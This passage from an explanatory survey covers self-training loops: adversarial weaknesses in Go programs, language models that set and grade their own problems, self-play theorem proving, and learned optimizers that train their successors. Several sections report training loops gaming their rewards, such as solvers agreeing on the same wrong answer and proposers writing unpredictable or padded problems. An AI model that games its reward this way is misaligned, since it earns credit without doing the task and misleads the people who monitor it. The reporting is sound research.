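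Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, since the network's only opponent has the same strengths and blind spots. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later trained networks on a million human games instead of self-play and tested them on 24 games played by the cyclic adversary. A purely convolutional network was still open to the attack 70% of the time. Large rings are presumably rare in human games too, so the more general problem may be a lack of relevant examples.

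A network that interleaved convolutional and transformer layers reduced that figure to 24%. This result is encouraging, but it was measured against an existing adversary, and Tseng and colleagues had already found that fixed attacks are easy to defend against. An adversary trained against the new network would be a harder test.

In July 2026, the top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match, as Kang (2026) reported in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. According to the Chinese newspaper *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026), Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the second game, Shin protected his lead with a carefully prepared opening and accurate endgame play. The match provides little evidence about blind spots or about how Shin would do without the head start.

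### What kept these loops stable

AlphaGo Zero's longer run updated the network 3.1 million times without a reported decline, while the most stable label-free language-model run described earlier lasted about 1,000 steps. The rules of Go account for much of this difference. They score every game correctly, and nothing the network learns can change the scoring. They also specify the exact position that follows each move, so the program can search ahead for moves better than its first choice.

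Some tasks outside games have true results, such as writing programs that good tests can check, and language models that set their own problems rely on these results. An exact simulator is harder to find. A program can try out a million Go moves without playing them, but no rules specify how a patient will respond to a drug or a customer to an email.

In zero-sum games, each side also has a reason to exploit any mistake it finds. A strategy that no opponent can exploit is safe against people as well as programs. This guarantee does not hold when players need to cooperate. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Purely self-interested players accept any positive offer, so a program trained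 against itself could learn to offer one dollar out of a hundred. Many people would refuse that offer, and more self-play would not reveal the mistake.

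## What happens when a language model sets its own problems?

A Go program never runs out of practice material, because every game creates new positions and the rules determine the winner. A language model that learns from exercises can use up its supply, and then someone has to write more exercises and their answers. In self-play for language models, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. One model often plays both roles under different prompts. A proposed problem may be nonsensical or lack a single right answer, so much depends on how the system filters problems and grades answers.

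### Problems that Python can answer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used the Python interpreter for both jobs. Their model started from one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged. Each round then has four steps:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a new program with an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The problem passes the gate if the program finishes without an error, returns something, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output both times. That output becomes part of the answer key.
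3. The model attempts the problem several times. It has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

A correct answer earns the solver a reward of 1. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

proposer's reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

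A problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while an impossible problem earns nothing.

On a mix of coding and maths benchmarks, a coding model with 7 billion weights improved from 40.2% to 50.4%. A model with 3 billion weights gained 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the larger ones kept improving.

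Most of the gain was in maths, which the model had not practised, so some of it probably came from drawing out abilities the model already had. The general-purpose version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 46.8% after training, almost the same as Alibaba's instruction-trained version (46.7%). Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points.

### Problems that only the model can answer

Most questions don't come with an interpreter. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the model supply the answers as well. They made two copies of a model, a proposer and a solver, and trained them in turn:

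1. The proposer writes maths questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label.
2. The proposer trains on a reward that is highest when half the answers match the label. If p is the matching share, the reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch.
3. The updated proposer writes 8,000 questions. A filter keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers match the label.
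4. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps and earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label.

The table shows average scores on seven maths benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3. The last column gives the share of labels that Google's Gemini judged correct for the largest model.

| Round | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | Correct labels (4 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
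| Untrained | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 | |
| 1 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 71% |
| 2 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 56% |
| 3 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 | 49% |
| 4 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 | 42% |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. The labels got worse throughout. A separate check with GPT-4o gave higher figures but the same trend, with label accuracy falling from 79% to 69% to 63% over three rounds. The design contributes to this decline by selecting questions on which the majority vote is less reliable. If all ten answers to a question agree, the label is probably right, but the proposer earns nothing for the question and the filter discards it. The system also can't distinguish a hard question from a badly worded one with two plausible answers, which would earn the proposer the full reward.

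Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels alone caused the decline. Label accuracy was similar at all three sizes, yet the smallest model peaked when 71% of its labels were correct and the largest was still improving at 49%. They suspect a loss of variety, as in model collapse. However, larger models might be less affected by wrong labels, and some of the differences between rounds are too small to tell exactly when the models peaked.

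Using separate weights to set and solve the problems helped. When the 4-billion-weight model used the same weights for both, its score peaked in the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth. By the third round, only about a third of its labels were correct.

In the short run, a loop without a verifier can do better than one with a verifier. When Huang and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-weight model with Absolute Zero, which has a verifier, it scored 46.4 on the maths benchmarks, below the best score with R-Zero, which has none. However, R-Zero practised maths directly, while Absolute Zero practised only code.

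Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, tried a variant that starts from only a topic. For maths, the solver's reward comes from a majority vote. For programming, the proposer writes five tests with each problem, and the reward is the share that the program passes. A 3-billion-weight model improved from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. A reward for correct formatting alone raised the linear-equation score to 55%, so most of that gain didn't depend on the majority vote.

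### Separating the gate from the reward

Absolute Zero and R-Zero differ in both their gates and their rewards, so comparing them can't show which matters more. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the gate and the reward separately. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model for up to 700 steps, using the same weights to set problems and to solve them.

The solver received either a true reward, based on whether each answer matched Python's output, or an agreement reward, equal to the share of the model's 16 answers that matched the answer being scored. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed. With the gate on, a program entered the training pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. Every readable proposal entered the pool when the gate was off.

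The first task was to predict the output of Python programs. The second used a small language that was invented for the experiment and that the model hadn't seen in pretraining. The language has 15 operators, such as addition and "if-then-else", and two whole-number variables. Every valid program in it has exactly one output, a whole number.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
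| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True | True | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True | True | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | True | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python task, the model learned with the gate and collapsed without it under every reward tested. Accuracy on two other kinds of programming task followed the same pattern. The small-language scores come from 150 test problems and have a standard error of about 0.04, so the gains there could partly be chance, but the falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large to be chance.

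In one of the two kinds of collapse, the solver was rewarded when its answers agreed, and the model learned to give the same wrong answer in every attempt. On the Python task, the gap between reward and accuracy reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, which means the model was earning nearly the full reward for answers that were almost all wrong.

When the solver's reward was accurate, the problems became useless. The training pool filled with programs whose output depends on something the solver can't predict. For example, Python turns a word into a different number, called a hash, each time the interpreter starts. If a program prints that number, the recorded output is real, but nobody could work it out from the code. Careful reasoning then earns the same reward as guessing, so the solver learns nothing useful.

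Experiments in the small language separate these two causes. Its programs can't have ambiguous outputs, so the second kind of collapse can't occur, and the solver with a true reward stayed near its starting level even without the gate. The solver rewarded for agreement still declined, so that collapse comes from the reward and the training process. The second kind comes from what Python allows a program to do.

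Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is sufficient for stability and that no reward is sufficient without one. The second claim is less secure. Their reward for the proposer is highest for problems that the solver never solves, so it directly encourages unpredictable programs. Absolute Zero gives no reward for such problems, but the experiment doesn't include that rule. The rule probably wouldn't be enough on its own, because the solver would sometimes correctly guess the output of a program that prints a random coin toss, and the proposer would then still be rewarded.

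### Why a proposer with the truth made collapse faster

With the gate off and agreement as the solver's reward, the model collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer's reward used Python's true output than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the grounded proposer paradox. They attribute it to the true reward steering the proposer toward clean, well-structured programs. The solver's attempts can easily agree on these programs, and its reward requires only agreement, so better problems help it learn faster to agree whether or not its answers are correct.

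The evidence for this possible explanation is thin. Both Python runs ended near zero, and the difference in speed appears to come from one run of each kind. In the small language, the proposer with the truth did better, ending at 0.38 instead of 0.18. The explanation also conflicts with the same paper's claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks.

### A gate that leaks

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested gates that let in a random share of the programs they should reject. Both roles used rewards without access to the truth. When the gate let in none of these programs, the proxy gap on the training data was 0.16 and accuracy on the Python task was 0.674. When it let in 5% of them, the gap rose to 0.44 but accuracy was nearly unchanged at 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, but only 0.004 at 40%.

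The share of bad programs in the training pool depends on how many the proposer writes as well as on these leak rates. If a leak teaches the proposer to write more bad programs, their share grows even though the leak rate stays the same. This could explain why self-play breaks down at error rates that other training can tolerate. Pu and colleagues cite a study by Plesner and colleagues in which training on a fixed set of problems still produced most of the normal gains with a verifier that was wrong up to 15% of the time. The comparison is loose because the verifier's errors affected the grades, while the leaks in self-play affected the choice of problems.

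Even a 5% leak could do harm. In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked at 5%. Accuracy stayed close to the strict run's through step 400, so a 200-step test of the leak would not have revealed a problem. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 in the strict run.

For monitoring, the choice of test matters as much as how often it is run. At a 40% leak, the model almost completely lost the skill it was training on, but its average score across several kinds of task rose slightly, from 0.313 to 0.329. A separate test of that skill would have revealed the problem. The proxy gap gave an earlier warning, but it didn't indicate whether or when accuracy would fall.

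If a developer can get true answers just by running a program, they might as well use them in the gate and the reward, not only to measure the gap. Measuring the gap is more useful when each check takes a lot of work, such as when an expert has to mark the answers, because a small random sample is enough to estimate the gap.

### How self-made problems narrow

If one kind of problem earns a high reward, training pushes the proposer to write more of the same. R-Zero's repetition penalty counters this by grouping questions that share many words and reducing the reward for those in large groups. Without the penalty, the average maths score fell from 49.1 to 45.8. Shared wording is a crude measure of similarity, however, because two questions can need the same method without having many words in common.

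Another option is to train the proposer less, or not at all. An untrained proposer can't learn to exploit its reward, but it also can't adapt as the solver improves. When Huang and colleagues used one, the 4-billion-weight model reached only 45.0 on the maths benchmarks.

### Theorem proving, where every proof is checked

Formal mathematics has an especially strict verifier. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer checks every step, so a false statement can't enter training with an accepted proof. Dong and Ma used this checking in their 2025 Self-play Theorem Prover (STP). *Bourbaki* (2025) describes STP as having one role that proposes theorems just beyond the prover's current ability and another that tries to prove them, along with a set of existing theorems. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's theorems tended to concentrate on a few topics even when its starting examples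 were varied.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined what goes wrong over longer runs. A 7-billion-parameter prover attempted each of 3,323 theorems eight times per round. For each theorem not yet proved, a proposer wrote a related but easier one. The proposer's reward was the product of two scores. The first was the share of proof attempts on the new theorem that failed, but it was set to zero if all of them failed or the theorem was among the easiest 30%. The second came from a third copy of the model, the guide, which judged whether the new theorem was relevant and clearly stated.

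Without the guide, the proposer eventually produced long statements made of parts joined by "or". A statement such as "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so a proposer can make it longer and more confusing without adding useful mathematics. The share of theorems in this form rose from under 10% to over 80%, and their conclusions became nearly ten times as long as those in the original set. The solver had more provable problems to train on, but this didn't help it solve more of the original theorems.

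Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate what share of the theorems each method would eventually prove. The estimate was 67.1% with the guide, 65.5% without it and about 60% for ordinary reinforcement learning without self-made problems. The guide's 1.6-point benefit is small, and not far above the 1.1-point variation they found when refitting the curve. Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem seems to have mattered more. When they removed both the theorem and the guide, self-play did no better than ordinary training. An untrained proposer did better than that, but worse than a trained one without the guide.

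These numbers count every theorem the model has proved at least once, so they would not fall even if the model could no longer prove half of them. For the full method, Bailey and colleagues also measured how many theorems the current model could prove in eight attempts, and this number rose steadily.

After about 6.3 million attempts, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion weights proved in four attempts per theorem. The small model had practised on these same theorems for many rounds, so the result shows that the practice helped, but not that the small model was better at mathematics overall.

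The solver can also stall the loop. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm that compares answers within a group as GRPO does, its policy entropy fell quickly. The solver then proved each new theorem either every time or never. Both cases gave the proposer no reward, so it stopped learning, and self-play did no better than CISPO alone. Entropy stayed stable with an algorithm that trained the solver only on successful proofs of theorems it solved at most half the time.

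### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

The theorem-proving results limit the claim by Pu and colleagues, because the proposed problems still degenerated even though Lean accepted only valid proofs. Checking validity keeps errors out of the training data but doesn't measure whether the correct examples are worth learning from. Bailey and colleagues improved the problems by changing the reward and the prompt while keeping the same proof checker.

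A strict gate didn't produce lasting improvement in the experiments by Pu and colleagues either. In the Python run with true rewards, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored problems until about step 440, when it stopped improving. In the run with agreement rewards and no leak, fewer than 1% of late proposals entered the training pool. Letting in more invalid programs didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside problems from time to time.

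A strict gate does not make every reward safe. In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, the agreement reward caused a collapse even on human-written competition problems, which were well posed enough to pass any gate. Easier problems delayed the collapse, so the gated runs of Pu and colleagues may have stayed stable partly because their problems suited the model's ability. Lin's programming runs declined even with human-written problems and correct grades.

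The gate matters most when the proposer can write problems with no usable answer. Pu and colleagues tested this on one small model and two tasks whose answers a computer can calculate. Their test doesn't show how a gate should work for history essays or medical advice, where running a program twice can't establish whether a question has one right answer.

### Newer ways to choose the problems

Several later methods keep R-Zero's loop but change how it selects problems. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the proposer sees a few human-written examples, and the solver trains on medium-difficulty problems from both human and generated sets, so the human data gives the loop a fixed reference. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the proposer when several versions of the solver disagree. This may produce more informative questions, but badly worded questions can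 also cause disagreement.

*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) trains only the solver, so the proposer can't learn to exploit its reward. The labels still come from the solver's own answers, which this change doesn't make more reliable.

For theorem proving, *CompassPlay* (2026) tries to measure the usefulness of a proposed theorem more directly. It compares how the proposed theorem would change the solver's weights with how a verified proof of a related theorem would change them. The proposer gets a higher reward when the two changes point in similar directions. The experiments use the same 3,323 theorems as Bailey and colleagues, but run each method only once.

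In theory, a proposer could keep supplying useful theorems for a long time. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats mathematics as a network in which related theorems are neighbors. If the network is well connected and the trained prover meets certain guarantees, a proposer that moves randomly between neighbors is enough to make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. The paper also suggests choosing theorems to increase diversity, because the proposer can otherwise stay in a region full of complicated but unimportant statements.

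## Can a learned optimizer train its own successors?

The systems described so far produced their own data, grades, opponents or problems, but a formula written by people still turned the results into changes to the weights. A learned optimizer is a neural network that replaces this formula. If it can train other networks well, it might also train a better optimizer, which could then train an even better one. Researchers at Google tested this between 2020 and 2022, with mixed results.

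### What a learned optimizer takes in and puts out

The simplest hand-written rule is gradient descent:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Adam, a widely used update rule, keeps running averages of each weight's gradients and squared gradients and uses them to adjust the size of each step. People still have to choose the learning rate, usually by trying several.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, used a network with only about 1,000 weights and ran it separately for every weight in the model being trained. Its inputs are the weight's gradient and current value, averages of past gradients over several time spans, and the number of steps so far. Its outputs are a direction d and the logarithm m of a step size:

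new weight = old weight − d × e^m

A learned optimizer uses the same small network to update every weight, so it can train models of any size. Later designs added a second network that takes in the training loss and information about a whole layer. The optimizer's own weights stay fixed while it trains a model, unlike those of a network that modifies itself as it runs.

Outer training sets the optimizer's weights:

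1. The learned optimizer trains a model on some task, such as classifying images. This is the inner training.
2. The outer loss measures how well that went, for example by the model's average loss during the run or its loss at the end.
3. An outer optimizer, normally Adam, changes the learned optimizer's weights to reduce the outer loss.
4. The process repeats with new tasks.

The tasks provide a fixed standard for this loop because the optimizer cannot influence how it is scored on them. In a self-training experiment, a learned optimizer replaces Adam in step 3.

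### Why the outer gradient explodes

The outer optimizer needs to know how a small change in the learned optimizer would affect the outer loss. Metz and colleagues work this out for the simplest case, in which outer training adjusts only the learning rate θ of gradient descent. After T inner steps, the outer gradient is

−g_T · Σ (I − θH_{T−1}) … (I − θH_{i+1}) g_i

The sum runs over steps i from 0 to T − 1, and g_i is the inner gradient at step i. H_j is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes with the weights, and I is the identity matrix. A change in θ shifts the weights slightly at step i, and each later step multiplies that shift by another matrix.

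For a model with one weight, each matrix is the number 1 − θh, where h is the curvature of the loss. With θ = 0.1 and h = 0.1, the factor is 0.99, and 2,000 steps shrink the shift to about two billionths of its original size. Where the loss curves downward, as at the top of a hill, h is negative. If h = −0.1, the factor is 1.01, and 2,000 steps multiply the shift by about 440 million. The factor works like the gain g in the error equation, but within a single training run.

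This makes long training runs extremely sensitive to the optimizer's settings. In one demonstration, Metz and colleagues trained a small network for 40 steps with Adam, using learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a difference of only 1%. The runs started out alike but produced drastically different networks. The outer loss, plotted against the optimizer's settings, develops near-vertical cliffs, where the gradient is enormous and gives little information about which direction is better overall.

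One remedy is to split the inner run into short segments and calculate a separate gradient for each. This keeps the products short, but it ignores any effect that appears after the segment ends. Metz and colleagues tested this by training Adam's learning rate on inner runs of 10,000 steps, starting from 0.001, which was already close to the best value. With short segments, outer training lowered the learning rate and made the outer loss worse, while with segments of 1,000 steps or more it raised the learning rate and improved the loss.

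A likely reason is that smaller steps immediately reduce the jitter caused by random batches of data, while the harm from slower learning appears only later. A short segment therefore includes the benefit but misses most of the harm. This bias is worse than ordinary noise because averaging over more segments doesn't remove it.

### Smoothing out the cliffs

Metz and colleagues instead smoothed the outer loss by averaging it over many random perturbations of the optimizer's weights, and minimized that average. They combined two estimates of its gradient, one of which uses backpropagation to trace each weight's effect backward through every inner step and averages the results over the perturbations.

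The other, called evolution strategies, needs only the losses. It moves the optimizer's weights by a small distance σ along a random direction n, then by the same distance the opposite way, and runs inner training with both versions:

estimated gradient = (L₊ − L₋) / 2σ × n

If σ is 0.01 and the two losses are 2.30 and 2.34, the estimated slope along n is −2, so the outer optimizer moves the weights toward the first version. The formula contains no product of matrices that could explode. But each pair of runs tests only one random direction out of thousands, so the estimate is noisy and outer training needs many pairs.

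The combined gradient estimate weights each of its two component estimates by the inverse of its variance, so one with 100 times the variance of the other gets a hundredth of the weight. Early in outer training, the backpropagation estimate had a variance about five orders of magnitude lower than the evolution strategies estimate. Later its variance was about twenty orders of magnitude higher, and almost all the weight had shifted to evolution strategies. The resulting optimizer trained small image classifiers faster than tuned Adam, even in wall-clock time, but its designers had trained it specifically for this kind of model.

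### 2020: one generation of self-training

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, trained a more general optimizer on about 6,000 tasks, using only evolution strategies. They began with segments of 240 to 360 steps, then switched to persistent evolution strategies. This variant keeps track of all the perturbations since the start of an inner run, so it counts an early change's effect on later segments and removes the bias from cutting the run short.

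On new tasks, the optimizer did better on average than Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task. It did worse than a search over 1,000 settings of a hand-designed optimizer.

Metz and colleagues then used the finished optimizer to train new, randomly initialized optimizers of the same design. For the first 10,000 outer steps, the new optimizers improved about as fast as optimizers trained with tuned Adam, but then their performance got worse. The finished optimizer had been trained on inner runs of 10,000 steps, so the team suspects that it needed training on longer ones.

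The trainer also made no progress until the researchers clipped every outer gradient to between −0.1 and 0.1, as they had done for Adam. This surprised them because the optimizer had its own clipping mechanism. Self-training therefore depended on a hand-written safeguard even during its successful phase.

The experiment shows that a learned optimizer can replace Adam for a while, but the new optimizers didn't train others, so it couldn't show whether errors would grow or shrink over several generations. Training an optimizer changes the rule that updates a model. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts this as recursive self-improvement only if the process also revises the procedure that trains the rule, then uses the revised procedure in later rounds.

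### 2021: optimizers that train one another

The next experiment came closer to that definition. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) started with ten randomly initialized optimizers and had them train one another, without using Adam or any other hand-designed optimizer.

Population-based training selected the better optimizers. About every three hours, it compared two randomly chosen optimizers on 100 tasks and kept the winner's weights and the outer optimizer that had been training them. Half the time, it then replaced that outer optimizer with a different one chosen at random from the population. It also had a 10% chance of changing the length of the inner segments to 200, 300, 400 or 800 steps.

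At first, the optimizers either diverged or learned very slowly, because the optimizers training them were just as random. After several days, they matched Adam using a single learning rate for all tasks. Outer training then sped up, because the optimizers doing the training had improved too, and the population eventually outperformed Adam using a learning rate tuned for each task. The run took 10 days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores, or nearly 14,000 core-years.

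Selection probably explains much of the difference from 2020. An outer optimizer that damages its trainee tends to lose the next comparison, and the better weights replace the damaged ones, much like a rollback. Performance on the tasks determines the winner, so an optimizer can't gain by agreeing with others in the population.

Metz and colleagues also credit the population with making training more stable, but they describe only one population and no run without selection for comparison. They measured the advantage over Adam on the kinds of tasks used in training, so the result doesn't show how well these optimizers would handle unfamiliar tasks.

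The speed-up was positive feedback, but the improvement would not necessarily have continued indefinitely. A better trainer finds good weights for the next optimizer sooner, but it doesn't enlarge the optimizer's network or add new tasks. The network's size and the range of tasks limit how good the optimizer can become, so the feedback may mainly have brought the population to its plateau faster.

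### VeLO and the verdict of 2022

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) scaled up outer training to about 4,000 TPU-months (TPUs are Google's AI chips), using many more kinds of task and Adam as the outer optimizer. VeLO needs no tuning, and it trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks, including about half on which it was more than four times as fast.

The team had to intervene several times in VeLO's own training. After 17 days, they moved from small to medium-sized problems and reduced the batch for each outer step from 131,072 tasks to 40,960. VeLO then began to diverge on the evaluation tasks it handled worst, so the team rolled back to an earlier version and doubled the batch. When they later found that VeLO did poorly on long inner runs, they raised the maximum length from 20,000 to 200,000 steps. They often based these decisions on the tenth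 percentile of task scores rather than the average, which could have hidden failures on a few tasks.

In an appendix, Metz and colleagues tested VeLO as an outer optimizer:

| Optimizer that VeLO trained | Tasks for the new optimizer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small designs, evolution strategies | One image task at a time | Matched or beat Adam in two tests; diverged in a third |
| Small designs, backpropagation | One image task at a time, 10 to 100 inner steps | Matched or beat Adam in all five tests, but less stably |
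| Small design | Four simple image tasks | Matched tuned Adam |
| VeLO's design | Four simple image tasks | Diverged; with four times the batch, more stable but behind tuned Adam |
| VeLO's design | VeLO's full training setup | Quickly diverged |
| The 2020 design | VeLO's full training setup | Kept improving |

They concluded that self-improving optimizers were not yet feasible. They gave two reasons: training an optimizer differs too much from VeLO's usual tasks, and the resulting optimizers tend to become unstable.

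Noise and the difficulty of training VeLO's design seem to have combined to cause the problem. A larger batch made training the design on the simple tasks much more stable, which suggests that noise mattered. The full-scale test used a batch of 20,480 tasks, half the size at which VeLO's own training under Adam had run into problems. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because VeLO could train the 2020 design in the same setup. VeLO's design is harder to train because one network generates the weights of many smaller ones, so the smaller networks' outputs depend on products of learned quantities. VeLO's training tasks had included some learned optimizers, but evidently not enough to prepare it for a copy of itself.

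The successful full-scale run also doesn't show that VeLO could improve itself, because VeLO was training an older, weaker design rather than one at least as good as itself. The team lacked the compute for careful studies at this scale, so these runs are better evidence that self-training was fragile than of what would have fixed it.

### Celo: splitting the rule from the step size

Training VeLO took so much computing power that most researchers could not run similar experiments. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) trained an optimizer in 24 GPU-hours on four simple tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. They first trained the update rule, then froze it and trained a separate network to scale all the steps up or down during a run. They also rescaled each model's weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, which exposed the optimizer to gradients of many sizes.

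Each optimizer's score is tuned Adam's final loss divided by the optimizer's final loss, so 1 means equal to Adam and higher is better. Across 17 new tasks, Celo averaged 1.20, leaving out the highest and lowest quarter of results. Training both parts of Celo at once gave a score of only 0.89. The original VeLO scored 1.41, but these tasks resembled the ones it was trained on.

Celo was unstable on larger problems from a standard optimizer benchmark. Training worked when Moudgil and colleagues combined Celo's learned schedule with Adam's update rule, which suggests that the learned update rule caused the instability. The combination's final performance was still worse than that of well-tuned alternatives.

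### Celo2: a limit on every step

*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reduced outer training to 4.5 GPU-hours. The resulting optimizer remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the models it learned on. With the same amount of tuning, it was competitive with AdamW, a common version of Adam.

An important change was output normalization. The network proposes an update Δ for all the weights in a layer, and Celo2 divides it by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared entry:

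change in weights = −learning rate × Δ / RMS(Δ)

Suppose the network proposes changes of 3 and −4 for two weights. Dividing them by their RMS, about 3.54, gives normalized changes of 0.85 and −1.13. Proposed changes of 3,000 and −4,000 would give the same result. With a learning rate of 0.001, each weight moves by roughly 0.001 regardless of the scale of the proposed changes. This prevents the network from ruining the model with one enormous step, although the step can still be in a bad direction.

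To test this, Moudgil and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million weights. Its loss was 3.961 without normalization and 3.812 with it. Adding normalization only after outer training gave a loss of 3.992, so the network had to learn with normalization in place. Removing the random rescaling introduced in Celo had an even larger effect, raising the loss to 4.417.

The other major change was to let people set the step size again. Celo2's users try several learning rates and pair each with a hand-written schedule that raises the rate briefly at the start and then lowers it. Moudgil and colleagues argue that the learned schedule kept Celo from working on large tasks. That doesn't fit well with the earlier experiment, in which the learned schedule worked with Adam's rule and the learned rule failed. Celo2 changed both parts, so its success doesn't show which was the bigger problem.

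Celo2 also borrows heavily from hand-designed optimizers. It uses AdamW for some of the weights. For the rest, it uses a technique from Muon, a recent hand-written optimizer, to balance the strength of an update across different directions. On a 124-million-weight language model, a Celo2 variant reached a loss of 3.3559, compared with 3.3564 for Muon. The two methods differ only in the update they feed into the balancing step, which is an average of past gradients in Muon and the output of a learned network in Celo2. The learned part made almost no difference to the final result in this test.

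A simpler version of Celo2 used the learned rule for every weight, without the technique from Muon. It was also stable on this model, so the borrowed parts are not the only reason Celo2 is stable.

### What newer optimizers still leave to people

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) focuses on errors that build up over a long run. An error at one step changes the starting point for every later step, so an optimizer trained mostly on fresh, short runs gets little training on the situations in which it fails. The paper's method, ELO, often restarts inner training from a saved state near the point where an earlier run stopped improving.

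These harder starting points made outer training unstable, and in severe cases it collapsed. ELO therefore first trains the learned optimizer to imitate a hand-written one, AdamW or Muon, then gradually shifts to rewarding it for lower loss. ELO's version of Celo2 outperformed both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon was best at 1.3 billion.

Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, restrict the network further. It only sets the weights on stored averages of past gradients and the size of the combined step, so it can't produce a direction independently of those averages.

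Outer training took 0.87 GPU-hours and used inner runs of 160 steps, but the optimizer stayed stable for 100,000 steps when training a small language model. Its final loss was 3.46, compared with 3.81 for Adam. However, the Adam baseline used default settings, and Adam also trained the input and output layers in the learned optimizer's run.

Learned optimizers have become much more stable over long runs since the 2020 optimizer, which got worse after 10,000 steps of training its successors. Much of the improvement came from limiting what the network decides. Celo2 fixes the size of its steps, and Choi and colleagues' optimizer chooses only among combinations of real gradients.

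### Has anyone repeated the self-training test?

The only published repetition since VeLO appears to be one of Celo's 17 test tasks. In that task, Celo trained a small learned optimizer for 2,000 outer steps, with inner runs of at most 50 steps. Moudgil and colleagues don't report a separate score for it, but their other results imply a minimum. Celo's average shortfall against tuned Adam, counting only scores below 1, was 0.01 across all the tasks. Even if the whole shortfall came from this task, Celo's average score on it was at least about 0.75.

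Celo had some success training another optimizer. But the new optimizer had a simpler design than Celo and was trained on only one image task, so the experiment was closer to VeLO's easiest tests than to its full-scale one, which diverged. No later work appears to have tested whether a learned optimizer can train a full copy of itself, let alone repeat this for several generations. Celo and ELO were themselves trained with hand-written outer optimizers.

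Researchers could now use one Celo2 to train the next and repeat this many times, because its outer training takes only a few GPU-hours for 100,000 outer steps. The test would be demanding because each run would be twice as long as the image-classification run that Moudgil and colleagues used to test Celo2's stability, and the outer gradients would be much noisier than those of an ordinary model. Celo2's users have to set its learning rate, so researchers would also need to choose one for each generation or write a procedure to do it.

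## Do learned learning rules keep working beyond their training?

Researchers have also trained other parts of the learning procedure, such as the weights a model starts from and the way a game-playing agent learns from its rewards. As with learned optimizers, they do this outer training on one set of tasks and then apply the result to other tasks.

A learned learning rule can fail because it fits only the kinds of task it was trained on. VeLO, for example, trained many ordinary models well but not a full copy of itself. Training the rule on more varied tasks helps with this problem. A rule can also work in short runs but break down in long ones, even on familiar tasks, and using longer inner runs when training the rule helps with that. To tell the two problems apart, researchers need to test a rule on new tasks for the usual number of steps and on familiar tasks for more steps, but many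 experiments change both at once.

### Learning where to start

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed a method called MAML that learns only a model's starting weights, θ. Its outer training repeats three steps:

1. For each of several tasks, start from θ and take one or a few steps of gradient descent on a handful of examples.
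2. Measure the resulting model's loss on new examples from the same task.
3. Change θ to reduce the sum of these losses.

With one inner step and a learning rate α, MAML minimizes

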